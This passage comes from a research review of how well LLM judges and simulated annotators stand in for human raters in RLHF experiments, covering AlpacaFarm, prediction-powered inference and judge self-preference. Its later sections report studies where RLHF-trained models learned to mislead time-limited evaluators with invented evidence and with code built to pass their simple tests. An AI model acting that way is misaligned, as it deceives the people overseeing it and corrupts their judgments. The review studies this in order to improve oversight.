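| One crowdworker and the average of the other four | 0.61–0.63 |

The judge looks respectable in the first row but useless in the second. A better model wouldn't have helped. As Narayanan increased the judge's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, the average correlation with experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but the correlation with crowdworkers never exceeded 0.05.

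The obvious suspicion is that the crowdworkers were careless, but careless raters don't agree with each other. If a single rater's scores have reliability R (roughly, the correlation between two raters), the average of k raters has reliability

R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

and no judge can expect a correlation above √R_k with that average. For the crowdworkers, R is about 0.49, so R₅ is 0.83 and the limit is 0.91. Random error can't explain a correlation of 0.03.

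The experts and crowdworkers were apparently responding to different things. Differences between the 16 systems accounted for 18–34% of the variance in the experts' ratings but only about 1% in the crowdworkers', no more than expected by chance. The crowdworkers' scores depended more on which article a summary came from. Their scores were consistent but did not help identify which systems write better summaries.

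Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and saw one another's scores before the second, so some of their agreement came from adjusting to each other. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of judges, because few datasets have two separate panels for the same items. Even so, a researcher who checks a judge against experts and then uses it to replace crowdworkers is assuming that the judge agrees with crowdworkers, which nobody has measured.

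Model judges may be given a different task from the human raters they are compared with. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) reviewed how other papers used SummEval to validate judges. The human raters scored fluency from 1 to 5, seeing five summaries at a time. Various papers had judges score one summary at a time, on scales that ended at 3, 10 or 100, and one didn't define fluency. Chehbouni and colleagues borrow the social sciences' distinction between reliability (consistency) and validity (measuring the right thing). A correlation with human scores supports a judge's validity only to the extent that the human scores are valid.

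In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) report that LLM judges were consistent with each other but disagreed with human raters. GPT-5.4 analyzed 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and three senior law students and three LLM judges rated how thoroughly it handled each legal step. The judges' alpha with each other was 0.41, but each judge's correlation with the students' average was only between 0.16 and 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are reliable but not a valid substitute for people.

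That may be too harsh on the judges, because the students' alpha with each other was only 0.09. If this is taken as a rough estimate of R, the average of three students has a reliability of 0.23, and even a perfect judge could expect a correlation with that average of no more than about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is over two thirds of that. The students gave mostly fours and fives, which left little variation to predict. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a step was present at all, but with a kappa of 0.14, an example of the problem in the two-by-two table above. Students and judges also ranked the three prompts under study in the same order. The judges' closer agreement with each other suggests that they share some standard that the students don't have, but a study this small can't show whose standard is better.

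### Errors that a judge shares with the models it judges

Two judges can agree with human raters equally often and still give different results when comparing policies. Suppose people prefer each of two policies in 50 of 100 comparisons, and each judge agrees with people on 80 of them. If the first judge's 20 errors are split evenly between the policies, its results show a tie. If the second judge's errors all favor policy A, its results show A winning 70 to 30. Collecting more comparisons would only make the second judge's wrong result look more certain.

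Evenly spread errors also do some harm, because they shrink real differences. If people preferred A by 60 to 40, the first judge's ratings would favor A by about 56 to 44. A would still come out ahead, and a larger sample makes up for the smaller gap.

A judge that makes the same mistakes as a model it judges is likely to err in that model's favor. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with 9 judges and 39 models on 8,707 difficult exam questions. The models answered each question in their own words, and a judge decided whether each answer was right without seeing the correct one. A multiple-choice version of the same questions showed which mistakes each model made.

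Two accurate models will mostly agree simply because both are usually right, so the team needed a measure that allows for this. Their starting point has the same form as kappa:

similarity = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance for two unrelated models with the same accuracies. For two models that are each 90% accurate, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If their c_obs is 0.94, their similarity is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

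Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation doesn't reflect bias, because accurate judges resemble accurate models, which earn higher scores. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but it remained statistically significant for all nine judges. For example, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model marked 71% of the 7-billion-parameter version's answers as correct, compared with 67% of a Llama model's. Yet the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Keeping a judge from rating its own answers therefore doesn't remove self-preference, because the judge may also favor similar models. The paper also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

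Checking one judge against another may miss errors that both make, as it did with ensembles of reward models. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 26 chatbots by how often they encourage unhealthy attachment. The ranking hardly changed across three judge models, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96, but all three could still have overlooked the same behavior.

*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (Tang and Qu, November 2026) traced how shared errors affected an experiment's conclusions. The study used grammar tests made of paired sentences, one acceptable and one not. A language model passes an item if it assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Some items have bad labels, meaning that at most half of native speakers choose the sentence that the benchmark calls acceptable. Benchmark builders normally pay people to find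 these items, but Tang and Qu had Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna try instead.

On 348 English pairs, the models chose the same sentence as the majority of speakers 94–95% of the time, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9–20% of the bad labels, while a single person caught 47%. Most labels were good, so a model could match the majority on most pairs by rarely rejecting a label. The English catch rates are imprecise because that set had only 19 bad labels. On a French set with 112 bad labels, the models caught 38–46% and a single person caught 50%.

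Asking the models to rate each sentence separately caught more bad labels but also flagged many good ones, which tended to be on pairs that language models find harder. Tang and Qu tested ten open language models on the English and French pairs. Among pairs that most speakers supported, the ten models were 18.9 percentage points less accurate on those Gemini had flagged than on those it had accepted. They were also 13.7 points less accurate on pairs that a single person had objected to. Deleting everything Gemini flagged raised the ten models' accuracy by 5.6 points, because it removed many of the pairs that people get right and language models get wrong. Deleting the same number of pairs at random did not change their accuracy.

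The ranking of the ten models barely changed, with at most 2 of 45 pairs switching order. If all the models share the judge's blind spots to about the same degree, a comparison between them may still be valid even though every score is too high. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that the comparison is more likely to mislead when one model resembles the judge more than the others do, for instance because only that model was trained on the judge's labels.

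### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

A researcher who can afford a few hundred human labels doesn't have to choose between them and the judge. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a way of combining the two in 2023, called prediction-powered inference, which Calderon and colleagues list among several statistical corrections for model-made labels. The judge labels a large set of N items, people label a small random sample of n, and the judge labels that sample too. The estimate is

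judge's average on the N items + average of (human label − judge's label) on the n items

The second term measures the judge's bias and removes it. Suppose a judge prefers a new policy to an old one in 70% of 10,000 comparisons. On a separate random sample of 400 comparisons, the judge prefers the new policy in 72% and people prefer it in 63%. The correction is −9 points, so the estimate is 61%.

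The precision of the combined estimate depends on how often the judge and the human raters disagree. If they disagree on 15% of the sample, the variance of the difference between their labels is 0.15 − 0.09², or 0.142, and the standard error of the estimate is 1.9 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.4 points, so adding the judge improves precision as much as adding about 220 human labels. The judge's labels alone would give a standard error of less than half a point, but the estimate would be off by about nine points.

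A poor judge can make things worse. If it agreed with people on only 65% of the sample, the corrected estimate would be less precise than the human labels by themselves. To avoid this, one can multiply the judge's labels by a weight in both terms, and a judge that carries no information then gets a weight near zero. With the best weight and a very large N, n human labels do the work of

n / (1 − r²)

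where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. This gives correlation a practical meaning, as a measure of how many human labels the judge saves. With the average correlation of 0.55 that Narayanan's largest judge reached with the experts, 100 summaries rated by the expert panel would do the work of 143. With the same judge's 0.04 for the crowdworkers, 100 would do the work of 100.

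The method corrects an average but leaves the individual labels unchanged, so it can't repair labels used to train a policy. It also shifts the average towards the judgments of whichever panel supplied the sample, including any mistakes that panel made.

The outputs that people rate must be a random sample of those the judge scores. In studies of overoptimization, the policy keeps changing and may be learning to exploit the judge, so a correction measured early in training can be badly wrong later. Each point on the curve therefore needs its own sample. With a judge as good as the one in the example, a standard error of one percentage point would take about 1,400 human comparisons per point instead of 2,300, but a curve with 20 points would still take 28,000. Researchers could reduce the number of comparisons by having people check only a few points, including the most heavily optimized policy,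 where the judge's verdicts are most likely to have diverged from theirs.

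## AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators checked against human ones

Agreement on individual labels is only indirect evidence that an experiment would turn out the same way with people. A more direct test is to run the whole experiment twice, as Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) did in *AlpacaFarm* for several methods of training a chatbot from preferences. They trained and scored one set of models with simulated annotators and another with crowdworkers, then checked whether the methods ranked the same.

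### The two versions of the experiment

Both versions started from LLaMA 7B, an open language model that the team had fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with example answers. This model wrote two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and the annotators picked the better answer. After the models were trained, annotators compared each model's answers to 805 new instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of similar quality. A model's score is its win rate in these comparisons.

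The 13 simulated annotators were different prompts for three OpenAI models: five for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003. The prompts varied in their examples, format and how many comparisons the model judged at once. In two of the GPT-4 prompts, the team told the model to prefer long or short answers. The team also sampled the verdicts with some randomness, so the same annotator could give different verdicts on the same comparison.

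The team also flipped 25% of the training labels by replacing half of them with random labels, which are wrong half the time. This halved the cost of labeling. They didn't flip labels when scoring the finished models, because uniform noise doesn't change which model wins more often.

AlpacaFarm recruited its human annotators by testing 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on 25 comparisons and keeping the 16 who agreed with the authors more than 70% of the time. It later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That person was a clear outlier, but dropping them made the human panel slightly more like the simulated annotators it was supposed to check.

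Human annotation cost $3,000 for the 10,000 training labels and $242 for each model scored. The same number of simulated training labels cost about $60, at $6 per 1,000.

### How well the rankings matched

| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
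| LLaMA fine-tuned on 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| LLaMA fine-tuned on 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA without fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on its own best-of-n answers, and binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred answer from each pair. For models trained on preferences, the simulated column shows results when simulated annotators provided both the training preferences and the scores, and the human column shows results when people provided both.

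Dubois and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the human and simulated rankings of eleven systems, with two mismatches. People preferred the LLaMA model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples to the one fine-tuned on 52,000, while the simulated annotators preferred the reverse. Each win rate has a standard error of 1.7 points, so this disagreement could be due to chance.

The other mismatch is larger. People put PPO slightly ahead of ChatGPT, while the simulated annotators put ChatGPT ahead by almost 15 points. Dubois and colleagues don't consider this a major mistake, because they wouldn't expect a 7-billion-parameter model to be much better than ChatGPT. They had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and both kinds of annotator liked long answers. They may be right about ChatGPT, but the test uses human judgment as its standard, so this is an odd reason to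 discount the mismatch.

ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave the same answers in both versions, so their win rates must have been about nine points higher in simulation because of the judges. The team found that simulated annotators favored answers from the model they ran on, and nine of the 13 ran on GPT-4 or ChatGPT. Noisier judges also pull every win rate towards 50%, which would explain part of the gap.

The correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it sounds because it includes systems as far apart as GPT-4 and untuned LLaMA, which almost any judge could put in order. Among the six systems that the team trained, the correlation was 0.94, which is what a swap between two neighbors in the ranking gives. Two of the six had never learned from preference labels. The other four, PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and binary FeedME, came out in the same order with simulated and human annotators, which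 would happen by chance one time in 24.

The check also couldn't show whether the simulator had wrongly rejected a good method, because the team never had people evaluate two other methods that did badly during development. DPO, which tied with PPO in simulation, has no human evaluation either.

Other details transferred less well than the ranking. PPO lost to Davinci003 in simulation but beat it with human annotators. The KL penalty chosen for PPO was also ten times larger with human labels than with simulated ones, which AlpacaFarm attributes to the different scale of the reward models' scores.

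### Why the most consistent judge gave the wrong result

AlpacaFarm's 13 simulated annotators and random label flips seem unnecessary, because a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people just as well. The single prompt matched the majority vote of three people about 65% of the time, compared with 65% for the pool of 13 and 66% for another person. The best GPT-4 prompt reached 68%.

The team then trained models with each kind of label and measured their win rates as optimization increased. With labels from humans or the noisy pool, win rates rose and then fell. With labels and scores from the single GPT-4 prompt, win rates never fell, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO. With human labels and scores, PPO's win rate was 55% and best-of-1024's was 51%, no better than best-of-16's. A researcher relying on the GPT-4 prompt would have picked the wrong method and optimized it for too long.

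Dubois and colleagues thought the difference came from variability. They measured how often a single vote disagreed with the majority of three others:

| Annotators | Disagreement with the majority |
|---|---|
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 |
| Pool of 13, no flips | 0.26 |
| People | 0.35 |
| Pool of 13, 25% flips | 0.43 |

AlpacaFarm then used best-of-n to test the annotator pool and the random flips separately. The pool of 13 annotators showed no overoptimization without flips. The GPT-4 prompt with flips did, and the effect was strongest when the pool and the flips were combined. The random flips therefore accounted for most of the overoptimization.

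Flips can do this without favoring either answer. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B 80% of the time. If 25% of the labels are then flipped, A wins 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25, or 65%. A is still the favorite, but its lead over an even split has halved, from 30 points to 15. For close comparisons, a reward model needs about four times as many labels to detect a lead half as large, so 10,000 labels with 25% flipped are about as useful as 2,500 clean ones. The reward model may also learn the errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes reward models that memorize wrong labels, which gives the policy mistakes to exploit.

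The simulator's success at reproducing overoptimization is weaker evidence than it seems, because AlpacaFarm tuned the simulator to reproduce it. AlpacaFarm tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimization.

That rate also made the pool noisier than people. If every comparison is equally hard, flipping about 12% of the pool's labels would bring its disagreement to the human 0.35. (The same rough calculation predicts 0.43 for 25% flips, which is what the team measured.) But even flipping 17.5% did not produce overoptimization. If the estimate is about right, the amount of human noise can't fully explain the overoptimization seen with human labels, and the kind of errors people make must matter too.

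People's errors differ from random flips. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that people disagree more on complex or ambiguous prompts, whereas AlpacaFarm's flips were equally likely on every pair. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Errors that lean one way don't cancel out with more labels, so a policy could learn to exploit them even when the total error rate is modest, which AlpacaFarm didn't test.

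### Overoptimization without noisy labels

Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with noiseless labels in 2022, so noise can't be necessary for it. Neither team tested why a perfectly consistent labeler produced overoptimization and an almost perfectly consistent one didn't, so any explanation has to be inferred from the two designs.

Overoptimization requires a reward model with errors and enough optimization to exploit them. The errors can come from noisy labels or from a reward model too small to learn the labeler's preferences. Gao and colleagues' proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, while AlpacaFarm's reward models started from a model with 7 billion. Dubois and colleagues also suggest that a judge with so little variability is very easy for a reward model to imitate.

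The 2022 experiment also used much more optimization. It sampled up to 60,000 answers per prompt, or about 10 nats of KL divergence, and most of its reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. AlpacaFarm stopped at 1,024 answers, or 5.9 nats, and kept a penalty in PPO. With more optimization, the models trained on GPT-4's labels might have got worse too. However, AlpacaFarm had only 10,000 labels, while Gao and colleagues trained on up to 90,000, and having fewer labels would tend to make its models more likely to get worse.

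The ensemble experiments of Coste and colleagues fall between these two designs. They used AlpacaFarm's instructions but had smaller proxies and drew more answers per prompt. Overoptimization was hard to see in best-of-n with clean labels, so they flipped 25% of the labels when they reproduced the 2022 results. Their proxies differed only in random seed, but even with clean labels some overoptimized and others, including the one with the worst loss on held-out labels, didn't. This fits the idea that noise makes the peak come sooner. If so, an experiment with clean labels can correctly show that overoptimization happens but still make it look safe to optimize for longer than it would be with human raters.

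It is less clear why flips should make quality fall, since one would expect them only to slow its rise. Gao and colleagues showed that independent, normally distributed errors in a proxy's scores can't by themselves make the gold score fall. Flipped labels presumably do more damage because they give the reward model errors shared by whole classes of answers, such as scoring all long answers too high.

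### A faithful simulator can be a poor teacher

Dubois and colleagues also had people judge PPO models that had learned from simulated labels.

| Source of PPO's training labels | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Noisy pool of 13 | 43% |
| No PPO (starting model) | 44% |

The noisy pool of simulated annotators best reproduced the course of the human experiment, but people liked the model trained on its labels no better than the starting model. In simulation, PPO had gained ten points. The simulated finding that PPO works therefore held up with people only when a new model was trained on human labels.

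Dubois and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and performance. Noise makes the simulation more realistic but the training data worse. Yet human labels were noisy too, and training on them produced the best model. This is probably because the same small group of crowdworkers gave both the labels and the final verdicts, so the preferences that appeared consistently in the labels were also the judges' preferences. GPT-4's labels had little noise but reflected somewhat different preferences. Its usual verdict differed from the majority of four people on about 33% of pairs. The pool without flips differed on 38%, so the noisy pool combined different preferences with heavy noise.

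Human and simulated annotators chose the longer answer at similar rates, 62% and 64% of the time, but the models trained on their labels behaved differently. With human labels, PPO's average answer grew from 278 characters to 683 after 40 steps, then shrank to 496 after 200. With simulated labels, the average was 637 characters after 20 steps and 863 after 80. The two runs used different KL penalties, which may explain some of the difference. Longer answers weren't necessarily more accurate. Asked who made Berlin, the model trained on simulated labels wrote that the Romans had conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium", and the one trained on human labels wrote that Otto von Bismarck was its mayor.

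Google researchers found a smaller gap between training on human labels and training on model labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) compared RLHF with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model supplies the preference labels. The labeler was the largest version of PaLM 2, and the policy and reward model used the smallest. The researchers added no noise to the labels. The labeler judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the resulting probabilities. The RLHF policies learned from existing human labels for the same data.

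Three people then rated each of about 2,000 sets of responses. The figures in brackets are adjusted for length.

| Result | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% (59%) | 73% (61%) |
| Helpful replies preferred to the starting model's | 63% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| Replies rated harmless | 88% (91%) | 76% (78%) |

When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful replies. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. More than half of both policies' advantage in summarization came from writing longer summaries.

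Human labels may have had less of an advantage here than in AlpacaFarm, because they came from datasets that OpenAI and Anthropic had collected years earlier. The tasks and models also differed, so the two studies don't really conflict.

Policies trained with AI labels were as good as those trained with human labels, even though the reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately. For helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on AI labels matched 67.8% of held-out human preferences, against 76.0% for the one trained on human labels. For summaries, AI labels from a simple prompt produced a more accurate reward model than those from a detailed prompt (77.9% against 74.2%), but the detailed prompt's labels produced a better policy.

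This is encouraging for someone who wants a working assistant, but it is weaker evidence on whether AI labels can replace human ones in an experiment. A researcher who used AI labels to estimate how harmless RLHF makes a model would have got 88%, compared with 76% using human labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues also had people compare finished policies, after choosing a checkpoint of each with help from a language-model judge. Two policies could tie in that comparison and still overoptimize at different rates.

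### Simulated annotators as a trial run

A simulated annotator can also help researchers decide whether a study with people is worth running. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) designed an interface to help people compare long answers. It splits each answer into short claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two answers.

The team first tested the idea with simulated annotators on 50 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dialogue data. A language model scored each reply for helpfulness, either as a whole or claim by claim. The simulated annotator then chose between them using the noise rule from *B-Pref*, where a constant β sets how reliably the rater picks the higher score. Splitting the replies into claims generally improved accuracy, and every version that split them beat the ordinary comparison when β was below 2. The simulation therefore predicted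 that the interface would help uncertain raters most.

In a study with 160 people, the interface raised accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3%, and by 6.4 points among participants who weren't fully certain of their answers. Accuracy here means agreement with the dataset's original human labels, which contain mistakes. People also took 18 seconds longer per comparison, and some found the extra information distracting on simple questions, but the simulation didn't model either effect.

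The simulation got the direction of the effect right, but perhaps partly by luck. Shi and colleagues describe the claim-by-claim score as an average, but their formula adds the claims' scores together. Suppose two replies, each scored as a whole, get 0.8 and 0.6. With β = 2, the annotator picks the better one 60% of the time. If each reply is instead split into eight claims that each get the same score as the whole reply, the totals are 6.4 and 4.8, and the annotator picks the better one 96% of the time. If the team used the formula as printed, splitting replies into claims would make the annotator look more accurate without giving it any new information. The human study doesn't have this problem, so the smaller gain it found is more trustworthy.

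A follow-up study with 36 people tested the interface with and without certain features. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full version, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the fading. The features ranked in the same order in the simulation, but with 108 comparisons per version, these differences could easily be due to chance.

### What researchers use now

Single judges have largely replaced AlpacaFarm's pool of simulated annotators for scoring finished models. AlpacaEval, which grew out of the project, uses one GPT-4 Turbo judge in its 2.0 version and adjusts for answer length. A run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes. Its reported Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena is 0.98. This matches AlpacaFarm's figure but measures something narrower, which is whether a judge ranks existing chatbots as the site's visitors do, without training any model on the judge's labels.

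Researchers often get training labels from one off-the-shelf model. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2025), for example, uses a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Specialized reward models can match people more closely. On held-out comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) agreed with people 81.2% of the time, against 74.3% for GPT-4o. But AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 prompt agreed with people as well as the alternatives did and still gave the wrong curve.

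AlpacaFarm's practice of flipping 25% of preference labels has stayed in use longer than its simulated annotators. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) applied it to AlpacaFarm's data to "more closely model real-world data distributions". The figure is a plausible rate of human disagreement, but Dubois and colleagues chose it because it produced overoptimization. A study that uses it to test a remedy for overoptimization is therefore starting from a setting chosen to produce the problem.

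Later studies have repeated parts of the human check. *RLTHF* (2025) trained models with DPO on human labels and on GPT-4o's. On Anthropic's dialogue data, training on human labels gave a win rate of 55.7%, compared with 49.2% for GPT-4o's. On Reddit summaries the win rates were nearly equal, at 60.2% and 59.2%. Because the study used only one training method, it can't show whether a ranking of methods would carry over from one source of labels to the other.

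*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) had people and four LLM judges compare a trained model with its starting point. By majority vote, the judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of cases and the original in 13.3%. People preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the original in 8.7%, and called the rest ties. Excluding ties, the judges preferred the trained model 83% of the time and people preferred it 85% of the time. The judges therefore agreed with people on which model was better overall, and differed mainly in how often they preferred either one. The human raters weren't experts, and the paper treats the comparison as a small diagnostic check.

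Unlike any of these later studies, AlpacaFarm trained several methods on both human and simulated labels and then had people rank the results. Its test was limited to four methods, one 7-billion-parameter starting model and fairly simple instructions that needed only a single reply.

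## Human evaluators' weaknesses that model judges do not share

AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators imitated how often people disagree, but people can also agree on a wrong answer. If a model judge didn't make the same mistake, the experiment would never show a policy learning to exploit it.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) looked for this effect in real people. The researchers trained models with RLHF on two tasks with known right answers, then asked people with limited time whether the outputs were correct.

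### More convincing without being more accurate

| | Reading (QuALITY) | Programming (APPS) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Choose between two answers to a question about a long passage, and argue for the choice | Write a Python program that solves a problem |
| True standard | The answer that three to five people settled on without a time limit | Passing every unit test, 34 on average |
| Starting model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | DeepSeek-Coder, 7 billion parameters |
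| Evaluators | 35 experienced readers, 3 minutes per question | 10 students who knew Python, 10 minutes per program |

A unit test runs the program on one input and checks the output. For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about similar questions and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena.

For each task, the evaluators judged outputs from the model before and after RLHF on 250 questions, without knowing which version had written them. No evaluator saw the same question twice. They gave their confidence that each output was correct, and the team counted anything above 50% as approval. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

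RLHF raised human approval in all three setups but barely changed correctness. The false positive rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that people accepted, also rose. The team calculated it only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the increase.

| Setup | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
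| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The readers in the first row were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than chance.

The evaluators put no less effort into judging the trained model's output. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading setups and for nine of the ten programmers. With so few programmers, the increase in their error rate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

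Before RLHF, the model often supported wrong answers to reading questions with irrelevant evidence, or began by arguing for one option and ended by arguing for the other. After RLHF, it argued consistently for its choice, using invented or selectively quoted evidence that seemed to fit. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators had trouble finding the errors by reading the code, so they relied on their own tests, which these programs tended to pass. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its clear structure made the error easy to see.

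### A stand-in that makes programmers' mistakes

Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model for the second task, so they ran a pilot study to see how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large numbers. The team therefore rewarded a program for passing the two simplest official tests, defined as the two that programs from the starting model passed most often.

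They later compared this reward with the evaluators' verdicts:

| Compared with an evaluator's verdict | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Another evaluator's verdict | 0.63 |
| Passing the two simplest tests | 0.59 |
| Passing all the tests | 0.49 |

If every verdict were yes or no and half were yes, these correlations would mean agreement of about 82%, 80% and 75%. Whether a program passes all the tests is the best measure of the program, but it matches these evaluators' verdicts least closely. This fault was observed in people as they worked, unlike the simulated faults in *B-Pref*.

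An additional experiment shows why the imitation mattered. The team trained policies with accurate rewards, given only for correct answers in one task and only for programs that passed every test in the other. People then judged outputs for 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the flawed rewards. A researcher who had replaced the human raters with a perfectly accurate judge would have trained a policy that really improved and found little sign of the problem.

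The two-test rule supplied only the training reward, and people gave the final verdicts, so it was possible to check whether a trick that worked on the rule also worked on people. The trick could have failed on people, because the evaluators could read the code and wrote tests the policy had never seen. Gold-model experiments usually omit this check.

The rule still reproduces only one habit of ten students with ten minutes each, so it can't reward a policy for exploiting another habit, such as a liking for confident comments in the code. Wen and colleagues didn't test more or less capable evaluators, and a professional reviewer with an afternoon would presumably catch many of these programs.

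### What other researchers found in the training code

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes its training as a standard RLHF pipeline and the misleading behavior as unintended. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think flaws in the code inflated the results.

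Most of the flaws are in the reading task. The reward model was given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the passage. The policy received only the first few hundred tokens (word fragments) of a passage that averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o estimated that this left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. Training could therefore teach the policy little except how to sound right, because the policy couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained policy gave the same letter for about 98% of questions.

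They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original setup.

It is less clear which change mattered. With the new model and instructions but still the shortened passages, the policy's accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the original policy couldn't improve, but its slight decline also depended on the model or the instructions.

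Wen's team told the critics that the limited information was intentional, because real evaluators can't check long texts either. That is reasonable to study, but the paper doesn't mention it. The limited information also doesn't match the human test, in which evaluators had the passage beside the argument and three minutes to search it.

The critique is also incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues ran no human study and reran only the setup with the Chatbot Arena reward model. A policy that is right 72% of the time could still have become better at defending its wrong answers, which a graph of accuracy wouldn't show.

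The programming result is better supported. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect. The programming experiment is therefore decent evidence, though from a small group of people, that a policy can learn to get past hurried evaluators. The reading experiment mainly shows what happens when nothing in the training process can check the facts.

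Some indirect support comes from *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which followed two open models, trained by other groups, through their training and tested whether their explanations helped raters spot wrong answers. One test used wrong answers to school mathematics problems that raters had accepted when shown the answer alone. With explanations from one of the models, Tulu 3.1, raters caught 72% of these errors before the model was trained on preferences and 60% afterwards. Part of the drop may be because the questions that a better-trained model still gets wrong are probably harder. The raters were also language models, so fluent explanations can mislead model judges as well as people.

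### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for comparison. The crowdworkers generally missed factual errors, and missed more of them in assertive answers. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers reported more in the cautious answers.

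Overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with a separate group's ratings of assertiveness. This alone proves little, because good answers may sound more assured. The error counts are better evidence, although Hosking and colleagues admit their own annotations aren't strictly unbiased.

Human raters' general impression of an answer also seems to affect how they judge its specific qualities. As an attention check, the team sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that the model had written for a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also as less factual, even though they had been told to judge whether the statements were true regardless of the request.

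### Agreement with the user

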